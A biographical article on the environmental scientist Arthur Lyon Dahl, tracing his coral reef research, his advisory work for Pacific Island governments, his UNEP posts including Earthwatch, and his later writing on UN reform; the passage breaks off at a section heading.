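# Arthur Lyon Dahl: from coral reef science and the UN Environment Programme to global governance

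## How did a marine botanist become an environmental adviser to the Pacific Islands?

Arthur Lyon Dahl is a marine biologist who advised the governments of the Pacific Islands on their environment and then spent thirteen years at the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), the UN body for environmental matters, with headquarters in Nairobi. Since retiring in 2002 he has written on reform of the United Nations. He is president of the International Environment Forum (IEF), a Bahá'í-inspired professional organisation for environment and sustainability. He also works with the Global Governance Forum, which publishes proposals for UN reform and whose profile of him, *Arthur Lyon Dahl*, describes a biologist specialising in small islands and coral reefs. Dahl, in *Topical Curriculum Vitae on Governance and International Organizations*, dates his main posts as follows:

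- 1969–1970: postdoctoral research associate, Smithsonian Institution, Washington
- 1970–1974: associate curator of algae at the Smithsonian's National Museum of Natural History
- 1974–1982: Regional Ecological Adviser, South Pacific Commission, New Caledonia
- 1982–1989: consulting ecologist to governments and international organisations
- 1989–1992: deputy to the director of UNEP's Oceans and Coastal Areas Programme, Nairobi
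- 1992–2000: deputy coordinator, then coordinator, of Earthwatch, the UN's arrangement for coordinating environmental monitoring and assessment across its agencies, Geneva
- 1996–1998: also Deputy Assistant Executive Director in UNEP's information and assessment division
- 2000–2002: director of UNEP's Coral Reef Unit, Geneva
- 2005–2010: coordinator of an environmental diplomacy course run by UNEP and the University of Geneva

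Dahl himself is the main source for his early career. Journal articles, conference reports and library catalogues confirm much, but not all, of his account.

### From seaweed to reefs

Dahl trained as a marine botanist, earning a bachelor's degree in biological sciences at Stanford University in 1964 and a doctorate in biology at the University of California, Santa Barbara, in 1969. According to Dahl's *Topical Curriculum Vitae on Algae*, from 1964 to 1969 he studied the ecology, reproduction, growth and fine cell structure of *Zonaria farlowii*, a brown seaweed. His long 1971 paper on the species connected the organisation of its cells with the shape of the whole plant, and that shape with the conditions in which the plant lives.

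In 1969 a leak from offshore drilling covered the beaches of Santa Barbara in oil and tar for weeks. Dahl, who was finishing his doctorate, interrupted his work on seaweed to join the first studies of the damage to the coast. A year later he described the spill to a school assembly on the first Earth Day. In *First Earth Day 1970*, Dahl (2020) counts this as the start of his environmental work.

By then Dahl was a curator of algae at the Smithsonian, and he spent much of his time diving in Belize, Panama, the Bahamas, Micronesia, Samoa and the Red Sea. In 1972 he lived for two weeks in an undersea laboratory off Puerto Rico to study the algae of deep reefs. In *Topical Curriculum Vitae on Coral Reefs*, Dahl says he helped Ian Macintyre, Klaus Rützler and Steve Smith organise what he calls the first international integrated reef research programme, as well as the Smithsonian's field station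 on the Belize barrier reef. Some 65 scientists and graduate students worked at the station, on the one-acre island of Carrie Bow Cay, over the next decade.

Algae need light and a surface to attach to, and a reef has far more surface than its area on a map because the coral folds, branches and overhangs. Measuring algae per square metre of map therefore gives the wrong answer. In 1973 Dahl proposed a surface index, the ratio of a reef's actual surface to that of a flat plane with the same outline. At the scale that matters to organisms visible to the eye, he found values as high as 15 near the crest of the Belize barrier reef, meaning that one square metre on the map held fifteen square metres of reef surface. He then multiplied the surface area by the share that each group of algae covered. On one strip with a flat area of 300 square metres, the larger algae alone covered more than 300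 square metres.

Dahl and his colleagues hoped to use measurements like these to build a systems model of a whole reef. Such a model represents an ecosystem as stocks, such as algae or the fish that graze on them, and the flows of energy and material between those stocks, so that a modeller can trace how a change in one part affects the rest. *A Preliminary Coral Reef Ecosystem Model* (Dahl, Patten and colleagues, 1974) presents the results of a working group planning a model of this kind. Dahl says the group included 80 scientists and lists himself as one of four editors. The group drew up the preliminary model as part of a bid to the US National Science Foundation, but the large comparative programme it was meant to serve remained a proposal.

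### Counting the corals of 1917 again

Dahl's work in American Samoa moved him from botany towards advising governments. He began surveying the reefs of Tutuila, the territory's main island, in 1969. His *Bibliography* lists two short ecological reports to the territory's government, from 1970 and 1973. The same fieldwork led to a study that reef scientists still build on.

Ecologists usually have no earlier survey to show how a town has changed a reef. Pago Pago Harbor is an exception because in 1917 Alfred Mayor, of the Carnegie Institution of Washington, counted corals in measured squares along a line across the reef at Aua. Over the next half century the US military dredged the harbour, tuna canneries opened on its north shore, and Tutuila's population grew to about 30,000. In July 1973 Dahl and Austin Lamberts went back to Mayor's line. Dahl and Lamberts (1977), in *Environmental Impact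 on a Samoan Coral Reef*, explain how they found it after a road had covered the beach and the tree that marked its starting point. Each man independently worked out the line's position from old maps, photographs and compass bearings, and their results were within a metre of each other.

A team of five with masks and underwater slates then repeated Mayor's count in ten squares, each 7.32 metres on a side, at the distances he had used. They left out his first four squares, because dredging had turned that stretch into a lagoon three metres deep. Afterwards they compared the corals they had collected with Mayor's own specimens in the Smithsonian. The four commonest groups had changed like this:

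| Living coral heads in the ten squares | 1917 | 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| *Porites* | 1,657 | 625 |
| *Acropora* | 1,317 | 1,023 |
| *Psammocora* | 388 | 120 |
| *Pocillopora* | 149 | 719 |
| All corals | 3,670 | 2,657 |

The total had dropped by 28 percent. *Porites* had fallen by 62 percent and *Psammocora* by 69 percent according to Dahl and Lamberts's counts, although they write that both fell by half. *Pocillopora*, which tolerates silt and quickly settles bare ground, had increased almost fivefold. More than half of the *Acropora* were juveniles. Black sea cucumbers had increased from 656 to 2,208, possibly a sign of more organic matter in the sediment. Conditions were much worse further up the harbour, where the stretch from the canneries to the docks had no living coral as far as the team could tell.

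Even so, Dahl and Lamberts did not blame the town for the losses at Aua, because they could not tie the change to any one human or natural cause. They knew that heavy rain had flooded the reef with fresh water in 1969. Mayor had not recorded the size of his corals, so they could only suspect from his photographs that the colonies had shrunk. The many small, young corals suggested to them that the reef was either under repeated stress or recovering. They leaned towards recovery, though only later surveys could settle the question.

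Other scientists have since made those surveys, and the hopeful reading turned out to be half right. Dahl returned after seven years and found even fewer colonies. Birkeland (2013) also interprets the 1973 survey more bleakly than the survey's own discussion does, noting that loose rubble had replaced branching corals between the dredged pit and the solid reef crest. Fenner, Coward and colleagues (2021), in *Different resiliencies in coral communities over ecological and geological time scales*, compared eleven surveys made between 1917 and 2019. They found that the crest had been seriously damaged several times and had always recovered quickly, but the reef flat behind it, where Mayor had found the densest coral, had deteriorated steadily for a century. This comparison depends on Mayor's careful work in 1917 and on Dahl and Lamberts having found his line.

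### An adviser for the region

Dahl had already left Washington when the paper appeared; it gives his address as the South Pacific Commission (SPC) in Nouméa, New Caledonia. The SPC, now called the Pacific Community, was the intergovernmental body for the Pacific Islands, and its post of Regional Ecological Adviser came out of a conservation symposium. SPREP's *This year marks the 30th anniversary of the Pacific Regional Environment Programme* dates the creation of the post to 1973, while Dahl dates his appointment to 1974. These dates could both be right if the commission took a year to fill the post. The symposium's date is less certain, because SPREP gives 1969 but also lists the proceedings of a regional symposium on nature conservation held in Nouméa in August 1971. The 1976 sequel was titled the second regional symposium, so 1971 seems more likely.

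Dahl had some exposure to environmental diplomacy before he took the job. He is a Bahá'í, a follower of a religion that began in nineteenth-century Persia and teaches the unity of humankind. In 1972 he represented the Bahá'í International Community as an accredited observer at the UN Conference on the Human Environment in Stockholm.

The work was practical and involved a lot of travel. In his first year he discussed conservation with governments in ten countries and territories, from French Polynesia to Micronesia, and drafted environmental legislation for Niue. His later work included draft laws for Solomon Islands and Tonga, advice to Western Samoa on national parks, a seven-week workshop on environmental planning in Papua New Guinea, a study of sewage and waste in Nouméa, and two educational films. He also edited the commission's environment newsletter. Much of this is recorded only in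 his own lists, but many of the reports survive as documents with dates and page numbers, which are better evidence.

His first large project was a regional ecosystems survey. In 1975 and 1976 he travelled through the islands as a consultant to the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), the world body for conservation agencies and societies, gathering existing knowledge of their forests, lagoons, reefs and other habitats. The survey classified these ecosystems and analysed where in Oceania each kind occurs. Planners need this information to choose parks, because without it a region can easily protect one kind of forest several times and leave another unprotected. He presented a 104-page version in 1976, and the commission published a revised one in 1980.

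### A reef survey for people who are not scientists

The Aua study had needed specialists who could tell one species of *Acropora* from another. Few Pacific governments employed such people. In August 1978 Dahl brought fifteen participants from five countries to Motupore Island, Papua New Guinea, to devise something simpler, and Dahl (1981), in *Coral Reef Monitoring Handbook*, wrote up the result. The commission printed it on waterproof paper so that surveyors could take it into the sea. The method runs like this:

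1. An expert studies aerial photographs, chooses the areas that matter most, maps the zones of the reef, checks the map in the water and trains local people to do the rest.
2. The expert picks plots typical of each zone, in water shallow enough to survey with a snorkel, and marks the centre of each with a stake, a drilled hole or a distinctive coral head.
3. The surveyor counts fish first, before anything else scares them away. The count covers a line 100 metres long and five metres wide, and takes in only butterfly fish and the larger predators: groupers, snappers and emperors.
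4. Holding a four-metre rope tied to the marker, the surveyor swims round in a circle, which takes in 50 square metres of bottom. On each circuit the surveyor judges how much of it one thing covers (sand, live hard coral, dead standing coral, plants and so on), on a scale from 0 for none to 5 for more than three quarters.
5. More circuits follow, to note which shapes of coral and plant are present and which shape dominates, to count animals such as giant clams, sea urchins and crown-of-thorns starfish, and to record rubbish or oil.
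6. Somewhere near the plots the surveyor measures the water's temperature, cloudiness and saltiness.
7. The team repeats all this in exactly the same place, once a year as a rule and every two months where it expects damage. Before a building project, the surveys should start at least a year ahead, to show how much the reef varies by itself.

A key sheet then lists danger signs and their possible causes. Ten or fewer butterfly fish on the line is a danger sign, as is a measure that keeps moving in one direction by two or more classes over three surveys. A shift of one class may just be a mistake. A lack of big predators suggests overfishing, and the disappearance of mushroom corals suggests that tourists are picking them up.

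This simplicity makes the scale coarse. Class 2 runs from 6 to 30 percent, so a plot could go from 28 percent live coral to 7, losing three quarters of it, without changing class. The method also relies on an expert's judgement to choose the plots. Dahl defends this because, in a place as varied as a reef, a single random sample would probably mislead more. He acknowledges that the method can only suggest that something may be wrong, and he wants trained experts to confirm a result before a government bases any major decision on it.

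In his curriculum vitae, Dahl calls this the first simple method for monitoring reefs. He had been more modest in the handbook, calling it a first attempt and listing every participant at Motupore as a contributor. UNEP reprinted the handbook as Dahl (1984), *Coral Reef Monitoring Handbook*, among its reference methods for studying marine pollution.

### How SPREP came together

Dahl's biggest claim from these years is that he organised the South Pacific Regional Environment Programme (SPREP), which began inside the commission and later became a separate intergovernmental organisation. In *Maurice Strong 1929-2015*, Dahl (2015) traces the programme to a visit in December 1974 by Strong, who had run the Stockholm conference and become UNEP's first executive director. Strong spent three days with Dahl in New Caledonia discussing what their two organisations might do together. The following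 year Strong gave a talk in Vancouver on the need for a Pacific environment programme, and UNEP's support followed. The only account of those three days is Dahl's, written four decades later in a tribute to a man he calls one of his heroes.

In June 1976 Dahl directed the second regional symposium on conservation of nature, held jointly by the SPC and IUCN in Apia, Western Samoa, and presented his ecosystems survey there. That year he also served in the secretariat of another Apia meeting, where government representatives met to conclude a convention on nature conservation in the South Pacific. The subject until then had been parks, species and habitats, but it widened in 1977, when Dahl organised a meeting of government experts in New Caledonia to plan a programme of environmental management and drafted the main planning document for the SPC and UNEP. He directed a second technical meeting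 in Nouméa in 1978, and another in 1981.

According to SPREP, four organisations reached a higher-level agreement than these working meetings could provide in 1978: the SPC, UNEP, the UN's Economic and Social Commission for Asia and the Pacific (ESCAP), and the South Pacific Bureau for Economic Co-operation, which served the region's heads of government. In 1980 the heads of government and the wider conference of Pacific states and territories received the proposals and formally established SPREP. A group drawn from the four organisations took charge of the programme, and the SPC ran it day-to-day in Nouméa. In *Topical Curriculum Vitae on Oceans and Coastal Areas*, Dahl describes himself as the programme's regional coordinator and as secretary to that group from 1980 to 1982.

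All this led up to a ministerial conference in Rarotonga, in the Cook Islands, on 8–11 March 1982. The organisers assembled 18 country reports and 13 topic reviews in preparation, according to UNEP's *The State of the Environment in the South Pacific*. Dahl drafted the reports for Vanuatu and Tuvalu, and he and Ian Baumgart condensed the collection into an overview for the ministers. The South Pacific Commission's *Report of the Conference on the Human Environment in the South Pacific* (1982) contains that overview, a declaration on natural resources and the environment, and an action plan for managing them. SPREP, quoting its annual report for 1991, treats the plan as the guide for its later work.

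Dahl describes himself as SPREP's organiser. SPREP's and UNEP's accounts focus on institutions, and UNEP describes a joint initiative of four bodies. But UNEP's introduction to the Rarotonga overview also refers to an initiative of the SPC, which ESCAP soon joined and UNEP supported. Dahl was the SPC's ecological adviser at the time, as the handbook confirms. His claim is therefore very plausible for the staff work: the drafting, the meetings and the travel between governments. This does not make him the founder, and he does not quite say that he was. The four organisations and the governments provided the authority, and UNEP and ESCAP provided the money.

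SPREP outgrew the arrangement. It left Nouméa for Samoa in 1992, and SPREP dates its life as an intergovernmental body from 1995.

### Consultant, 1982 to 1989

Dahl left the commission in 1982, the year of the Rarotonga conference, and worked as a consultant for the next seven years. SPREP remained a client until 1985. He also worked for the government of New Caledonia, a Kanak cultural office there, UNESCO, and the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, for which he wrote about protecting the resources of American-affiliated islands. He became interested in how islanders had managed land and sea before outside experts arrived, and reviewed what was known about these practices in New Caledonia. He wrote a 48-unit course for village use on managing the local environment, with a section on traditional methods, and ran a training course in Vanuatu in 1985. In 1987 he was using satellite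 images to study storm damage to reefs.

The main product of the period was his *Review of the Protected Areas System in Oceania*, which IUCN published in 1986. The ecosystems survey had recorded what kinds of habitat existed and where. The review assessed how well the region was protecting them, and much of it was a list of islands. Dahl scored islands separately for their importance to conservation and for the impact people had had on them. He describes the system as more quantitative than what came before. A conservation agency needs both scores, because an island of high importance and low impact is a chance to act early, while one that scores high on both may need rescue. Such scores still depend on the judgement of whoever chooses and weighs the criteria, and on how well scientists know each island, which varied a great deal in the Pacific of the 1980s. Dahl went on collecting island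 data, which grew into the Island Directory he later compiled for IUCN and UNEP.

Dahl was by now working regularly for UNEP. He organised symposia for it on protecting the Pacific marine environment in 1983 and 1987, and in 1986 he went to Nairobi as a consultant to its Oceans and Coastal Areas Programme, evaluating regional seas programmes in the South Pacific, Latin America and South-East Asia. He returned in 1988, and the following year UNEP made him the programme's deputy director.

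## What did Dahl do at the UN Environment Programme?

Dahl spent most of his thirteen years on UNEP's staff trying to get other organisations' programmes to work together. He had no authority over those programmes and little money to offer. Earthwatch, his longest posting, never became the system the 1972 Stockholm conference had planned.

### Oceans and islands, 1989 to 1992

The Oceans and Coastal Areas Programme in Nairobi oversaw UNEP's regional seas programmes, in which the countries around a shared sea agree on a plan, and often a treaty, to protect it. Fritz (1997), in *Earthwatch 25 Years On*, counts thirteen of them, including SPREP, where Dahl had already worked. Dahl reports that as deputy to the director he ran the expert and intergovernmental meetings on an action plan for eastern Africa, chaired a planning committee on marine mammals, and represented UNEP at the International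 Whaling Commission and at the convention that controls dumping at sea.

In these years he also finished the *Island Directory*, which he had begun in 1987. UNEP published the 573-page book in 1991. It has geographic, ecological and socio-economic data on a selection of some 2,000 islands, with tables for comparing them. Dahl's earlier review had scored the islands of Oceania one by one, and the directory allowed the same kind of comparison across oceans. He put a revised version online in 1998.

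### Who wrote the oceans chapter of Agenda 21?

In 1991 UNEP lent Dahl to the secretariat in Geneva that was preparing the Earth Summit, held in Rio de Janeiro the following year. He worked there on Agenda 21, the action plan for sustainable development that governments adopted at the summit, particularly chapter 17, on oceans and coasts.

Accounts of Dahl's part in the chapter differ, including his own. In the introduction to his curriculum vitae on oceans, he says he was responsible for the final drafting. Further down, he writes that UNEP seconded him "to assist in preparing" the chapter and that he "contributed to the preparation". According to a biography on the teaching platform Coursera, he drafted the chapter, while according to one on the Better Climate Governance site, he helped to draft Agenda 21.

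These versions differ less than they seem to. Secretariat officials assembled the text, government delegates negotiated it, and the UN published it under its own name. UN staff could not claim authorship, so there is no byline to check. Someone had to write chapter 17 before it went to the delegates, and a marine biologist from UNEP's oceans programme is a likely candidate. But the claim that Dahl wrote the final draft rests on his own word. "Helped to draft" is the safer description, because "drafted" credits one official with a text that governments negotiated.

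### Earthwatch before Dahl

UNEP transferred Dahl to Geneva in 1992 to work on Earthwatch, a coordinating scheme that had been a disappointment since UNEP launched it in 1973. According to Fritz, the specialised agencies, such as the World Health Organization, wanted no meddling in their work, and developing countries complained that the programme ignored their interests. UNEP soon dropped the name. It used a monitoring network called GEMS as a substitute but gave it no formal objectives, and GEMS ended up running separate projects with separate agencies. The agencies' working group on Earthwatch met in 1980 and then not again for fourteen years.

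Agenda 21 revived the idea. Chapter 40, on information for decision-making, called on the UN to fill gaps in data on urban air, fresh water, soils, the high seas and many other subjects, and to make the results more useful to governments. UNEP became the manager of Earthwatch and gave it a secretariat for the first time.

The list of posts at the head of Dahl's curriculum vitae has him as coordinator of Earthwatch from 1992, but elsewhere the document says he arrived that year as deputy coordinator. UNEP's *Consultative Expert Group Meeting on Environmental and Sustainable Development Indicators* (1993) lists him as deputy in December 1993, and UNEP's *First Meeting of the Earthwatch Inter-Agency Working Party* (1994) lists him as coordinator the following June, so UNEP must have promoted him in between.

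### How Earthwatch worked

Each participating UN organisation or treaty secretariat had a contact person, and by 1999 there were 53 of these contacts. Dahl's office sent out a questionnaire asking what data each body collected, which chapters of Agenda 21 the data covered, who received them, who else worked on the same subject, and what was missing. The office compiled the answers into a programme document, with tables that matched the UN's information activities to the parts of Agenda 21, so that agencies could see where they might work together.

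The contacts then met for about two days as the Earthwatch Working Party and agreed by consensus on what to do next. They had planned to meet at least once a year. UN System-wide Earthwatch's *Documents relevant to Earthwatch* lists six meetings between June 1994 and March 2000, with a gap of more than two years after January 1996.

The questionnaire also contributed to reports to the Commission on Sustainable Development, the intergovernmental body that followed up Agenda 21. UNEP was responsible for Earthwatch, and a department of the UN secretariat in New York was responsible for chapter 40 as a whole. They agreed to write a joint report, which the Commission received in April 1995, followed by another a year later. Chapter 40 had also proposed a separate "Development Watch" under the UN Development Programme. Many in the working party thought it made no sense to collect environmental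 and social data in two systems and then have to link them. Experts later suggested that Development Watch assess sustainability within countries and Earthwatch cover regions and the world.

Dahl's office had more success with the global observing systems, three networks that measure the climate, the oceans and the land. The World Meteorological Organization led on climate, UNESCO's oceanographic commission on the oceans, and the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) on land, while UNEP and the International Council of Scientific Unions co-sponsored all three. Each network had begun separately, which left overlaps and gaps. Dahl's office brought the sponsors together in Geneva in October 1996 and twice more in 1997, when they had a joint strategic plan. It then helped launch the Integrated Global Observing Strategy, a wider partnership with the space agencies and research programmes. The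 office drafted the strategy's main document and ran its website. The sponsors were still meeting every year in 2000.

### What the coordinator could and could not do

Dahl could do little more than persuade. Putting an Earthwatch label on other agencies' projects had caused resentment in the 1970s, so he encouraged the agencies to cooperate under their own names. Fritz identifies four main projects in the mid-1990s: the observing systems, indicators, UNEP's *Global Environment Outlook* reports and a common UN information system. Earthwatch was a partner in these projects but did not lead any of them.

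UNEP itself was poor. Its Environment Fund stood at 68 million dollars in the last year before the Rio summit, and then its budget and staff shrank. Dahl's office, in UNEP's *Progress Report on UN System-Wide Earthwatch* (1999), says that falling resources and the need to cover for vacant posts elsewhere had allowed little more than minimal implementation of its mandate. The report sets out what had become of each task the agencies agreed on in 1994:

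| Task agreed in 1994 | Position in 1999 |
|---|---|
| Easier access to UN information | A website with 30 to 40 visits a day, and a draft directory of partners |
| Joint reporting on the global environment | No Earthwatch report; agencies commented on drafts of the *Global Environment Outlook* |
| Early warning of new problems | Discussed at several meetings without a decision |
| Common standards for data | No separate initiative, because the working party thought existing coordination adequate |
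| Help for countries in collecting data | One workshop in West Africa and some training material online |
| More money for monitoring | Plans for a donors' meeting, since dropped |

In 1995 the working party liked a proposal for "Earthwatch Alerts", two-page notes on problems that policymakers outside any one agency should know about. UNEP's *Earthwatch Working Party 2* (1995) records that the agencies wanted a different name and that FAO offered to write the first note, on fisheries. It also records that UNEP was to produce and distribute the series. UNEP still had no resources for this four years later.

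From 1996 to 1998 Dahl also held the title of Deputy Assistant Executive Director. The Coursera and Better Climate Governance biographies both introduce him as a retired Deputy Assistant Executive Director, which is misleading because he gave up the title four years before retiring from UNEP as director of its Coral Reef Unit. Harvey Croze held the same title in 1994 and was Assistant Executive Director for environmental assessment by March 1995, so the deputy's post seems to have been the second position in a division, well below UNEP's second-in-command. Fritz confirms that the Earthwatch coordinator held a senior title in the division, but gives it as "Assistant Deputy Executive Director".

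### Verdicts on Earthwatch

Fritz wrote the fullest outside study of Earthwatch, as a young researcher at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria. Fritz thought the early Earthwatch rested on two mistakes. Its planners believed that agencies would pool their data because environmental problems required it, although each agency decides for itself whether to cooperate. They also expected good data to lead to good policy without anyone working to connect the two. In the 1990s, Earthwatch worked on that connection through assessments that interpret data for decision-makers. Fritz considers this the most promising approach so far, with much work still to do. The study is sympathetic to Dahl and relies on him as a source. Fritz interviewed him in August 1997 and took from him both a definition of assessment and the study's closing idea for further research.

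The next year, a task force on the environment that reported to the UN Secretary-General judged Earthwatch more harshly. The United Nations' *Recommendations on Information, monitoring, assessment, and early warning* (1998) described the Earthwatch website as excellent, but said that the decision-makers who might have benefited from the system hardly knew it existed. It also said that the underlying data had gaps, which UNEP's depleted staff could not find and correct. The task force wanted a quick review and then a transformation. Its chairman was UNEP's own executive director, Klaus Töpfer, according to a press briefing (United Nations, 1998), and he had good reason to draw attention to a shortage of staff. But Dahl's office conceded in 1999 that Earthwatch's coordination was too infrequent, and too short of expertise, to identify the world's environmental priorities.

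UNEP's observing and assessment strategy of that year proposed expanding Earthwatch. Dahl moved to the Coral Reef Unit in 2000, though by his own account he chaired one more working party in 2001. The UN System-wide Earthwatch (2001) website was last updated that August. A later leaflet, UNEP's *United Nations System-wide Earthwatch*, still advertises coordination as a service to the whole UN, but the site no longer works, according to another UNEP page. Earthwatch seems to have lapsed without anyone abolishing it. The agencies had their own programmes to fund, the *Global Environment Outlook* already took the place of a joint report, and the small Earthwatch office had lost the coordinator it depended on heavily.

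Many of the Earthwatch papers are now on Dahl's personal website, but there is little reason to doubt them, because other sources match. UNEP's document repository has its own entry for the 1995 meeting, with the same date and place, and FAO lists Dahl at the Earthwatch secretariat in Geneva.

### Measuring sustainability

Sustainability indicators are measures of whether a society or an ecosystem is moving towards or away from a state that can last. In December 1993 Dahl and Peter Bartelmus of the UN Statistical Division opened a three-day meeting of experts in Geneva on how to develop them. Workshops followed in Ghent and Wuppertal in 1995, and Dahl sat on the advisory committee of an international scientific project on indicators. Meanwhile, the Commission on Sustainable Development compiled 134 indicators for countries to try out. Its secretariat in New York led that work, and Dahl helped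 with the sheets that explain how to calculate each indicator.

The list sorted indicators into driving forces, states and responses. For fresh water, the amount a country withdraws is a driving force, the level of its groundwater is a state, and the share of waste water it treats is a response. The measure of withdrawals is simple to work through:

*water withdrawn in a year ÷ fresh water renewed in a year × 100*

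If rain renews 50 cubic kilometres of a country's fresh water each year and people withdraw 10, the indicator is 20 percent. If they withdraw 15 ten years later, it is 30 percent. Together, the two figures show the direction and speed of change, with the indicator worsening by one percentage point a year. At that pace, the country would reach a government limit of 40 percent in another ten years. Dahl was interested in how indicators could show this kind of change. His *Bibliography* includes a 1997 note on expressing indicators as vectors, which are quantities that have a direction as well as a size.

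A national figure can also hide a local crisis. Suppose a dry province of this country has only 5 of the 50 cubic kilometres but accounts for 4 of the 10 withdrawn in the first year. The province is using 80 percent of its water and the rest of the country about 13 percent, but the national indicator is still a comfortable 20 percent.

Few governments can keep track of 134 such numbers. The Commission later cut its list to 59 and arranged them by theme, as the United Nations explains in the report of a later expert meeting. The scientific project that Dahl advised instead looked for ways to combine many indicators into a few. A United Nations paper on the Commission's programme says this could help explore how the variables are related, make information easier to present to decision-makers, and perhaps provide early warning. But somebody has to decide how much each part counts, and if clean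 air is given enough weight, an index can rise even as wells run dry.

Committees produced the lists, and Dahl was one of many people involved. But his part is well documented, because his name appears in meeting reports and he published on the methods throughout the decade. After leaving UNEP, he extended the approach to indicators of values.

### Back to the reefs, 2000 to 2002

In his last UN post, Dahl returned to coral reefs, his first subject. He describes himself in his coral reef curriculum vitae as the first director of UNEP's Coral Reef Unit and one of the organisers of the International Coral Reef Action Network. Governments and conservation bodies had formed an International Coral Reef Initiative in the 1990s to agree on what reefs needed. The network was meant to carry out those plans, with money from the United Nations Foundation, a charity that supports UN work. Dahl chaired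 its steering committee from 2000 to 2002, with meetings in the Philippines, Mozambique and Mexico, and was its acting director in 2002. The source for his role in the network is his own account, which lists posts and meetings but doesn't show what the projects did for the reefs.

A report on monitoring coral reefs is firmer evidence. Dahl and Alan Strong led the team that produced it for the Integrated Global Observing Strategy, the partnership Earthwatch had helped set up. Corals bleach when unusually warm water makes them expel the algae that feed them. Satellites can detect the warm water over whole oceans, but people in the water have to find out which corals have died, so a plan for observing reefs needs both. Dahl had experience of each, through the surveys in Samoa and the satellite images of storm damage. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration published the report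 in 2003. By then Dahl had retired from UNEP, in August 2002, and had represented the reef network and the International Environment Forum at the World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg.

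## How did he turn to reform of the United Nations, and with whom?

Reform of the UN became Dahl's main subject around 2017, fifteen years after he left UNEP. In between, he worked on indicators, taught, and helped run a small volunteer organisation. He then joined the economist Augusto Lopez-Claros and the lawyer Maja Groff in proposing a UN with a legislature, a court whose authority no member could refuse, and no veto.

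### The International Environment Forum

The IEF grew out of meetings of Bahá'ís interested in the environment. Dahl's bibliography lists a Bahá'í environment conference at De Poort, in the Netherlands, in October 1997, and the forum's second conference there a year later. The forum held its 28th annual general assembly in 2024, which also suggests that it began in 1997.

The International Environment Forum has 555 members and 184 associates, according to its *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025). Together with the newsletter's subscribers, they come from 96 countries. The forum has no money and exists mostly online. Volunteers produce a monthly newsletter, hold webinars and maintain a website of about 1,500 pages. In June 2025 the annual conference drew 65 people to a Bahá'í centre near Oxford, and that autumn 102 people from 32 countries took a free online course on climate change. The forum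 also signs joint appeals and supports a coalition that wants governments to hold a conference on revising the UN Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the UN.

Members elect a board of seven each year, and the board chooses its chair. Dahl was president by May 2018. He had represented the forum at the Johannesburg summit in 2002, though not necessarily as its president. The post is smaller than its title suggests, since only 25 of the 555 members voted in the 2024 election and most probably do little beyond reading the newsletter. His fellow members matter more to this part of his career than the post does. They include Groff and Sylvia Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen, his regular co-author on how to hold governments to their environmental promises.

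### From indicators to institutions

The indicators Dahl had worked on at UNEP could show that a country was using up its water, but not why people who knew this carried on. After retiring, he looked for ways to measure the values behind behaviour. He describes himself in *Arthur Lyon Dahl, Ph.D* as a visiting professor at the University of Brighton and senior adviser to its project on values-based indicators for sustainability education. In 2014 he and eight co-authors published three toolkits: a sourcebook of methods, a set of student activities, and a guide for schools and their staff.

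A values-based indicator is a way to check whether a group acts on a value it says it holds. A school that says it values fairness, for example, could ask pupils whether they feel free to disagree in class meetings, and have an observer note who speaks. If 80 percent say they can speak freely but the same five pupils do all the talking, the school has found a gap between its values and its practice. This is useful to the school but much less useful for comparing schools, because another school may mean something else by fairness, and pupils may give the answers they think their teachers want.

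Dahl was also coordinating the environmental diplomacy course in Geneva. For the 2008 session he wrote an introductory paper on overshoot and collapse, which happen when a population uses resources faster than they are renewed. The next year's paper was about the financial crisis. Between 2010 and 2012 he helped coordinate a group that advised UNEP on international environmental governance, meaning which bodies make decisions about the environment and what powers they have. The group represented what the UN calls major groups, such as business, women, young people and indigenous peoples. Dahl, who at Earthwatch had tried to get agencies to cooperate without having any power over them, was now discussing what powers the institutions should have.

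He had thought about world government before. In 2001 he wrote the preface to Foad Katirai's *Global Governance and the Lesser Peace*. The Lesser Peace is the Bahá'í name for a political peace that governments agree on among themselves.

### What a reef can teach governments

Dahl also came to the subject through biology. He published *The ECO Principle: Ecology and Economics in Symbiosis* in 1996, and in 2017 he gave lectures applying systems science to social integration and to diversity. He argues that complex systems grow through cooperation, and a coral reef is his natural example. A reef-building coral shelters single-celled algae in its tissue. The algae feed it sugars they make using sunlight, and they use its waste as fertiliser. Together they can build a reef in water with few nutrients, and the reef houses many other species. If human societies work the same way, increasingly interdependent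 states will need to cooperate more closely to survive.

The reef example shows that partners can gain from cooperating while staying very different, but it is a weak argument for a world legislature. Natural selection aligned the interests of coral and algae over a very long time, because partners that did badly together left fewer descendants. There is only one system of states, so no similar process removes its bad arrangements. A government can also understand that a bargain would benefit everyone and still refuse it, hoping that others will make the sacrifices. And no part of a reef makes laws for the rest, so a reef is a better model for trade or scientific exchange than for a world executive.

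Reefs are competitive places too, as Dahl had seen at Aua, where one group of corals gained ground while others declined.

### The economist and the lawyer

Lopez-Claros has spent most of his career in international economic organisations. According to The Conversation's *Augusto Lopez-Claros*, he was a professor of economics at the University of Chile before joining the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and was its representative in Russia in the 1990s. After some years in finance in London, he became chief economist of the World Economic Forum, which runs the Davos meetings, and edited its *Global Competitiveness Report*. From 2011 to 2017 he directed the World Bank department responsible for *Doing Business*, which compared how easy countries made it to run a company. He now heads the Global Governance Forum and, according to the forum's *Augusto Lopez-Claros*, leads its drafting of a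 Second United Nations Charter.

*Global Governance and the Emergence of Global Institutions for the 21st Century* (2020), by Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff, describes Groff as an international lawyer based in The Hague. She has worked on multilateral treaties and at international criminal tribunals, and has taught at the Hague Academy of International Law. She studied at Harvard, Oxford and McGill, and now directs the Climate Governance Commission.

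Dahl's work with Lopez-Claros goes back to 2004, when he contributed a chapter on the competitive advantages of environmental responsibility to the *Global Competitiveness Report*. That December the two published a newspaper article on the same theme, and in 2006 they wrote a chapter together on information technology in Taiwan. None of this was about the UN, but indicators were part of both men's jobs.

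His first listed publication with Groff is a 2017 article in *Climate Policy*, which they wrote with Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen and three others, on how to hold states to account under the Paris Agreement. Under this 2015 climate treaty, each government sets its own target and nobody can punish it for falling short. In October 2017 Dahl gave a paper in Belgrade, "UN Charter revision as the foundation for peace". By then he, Groff and Lopez-Claros had entered a competition.

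### The New Shape Prize

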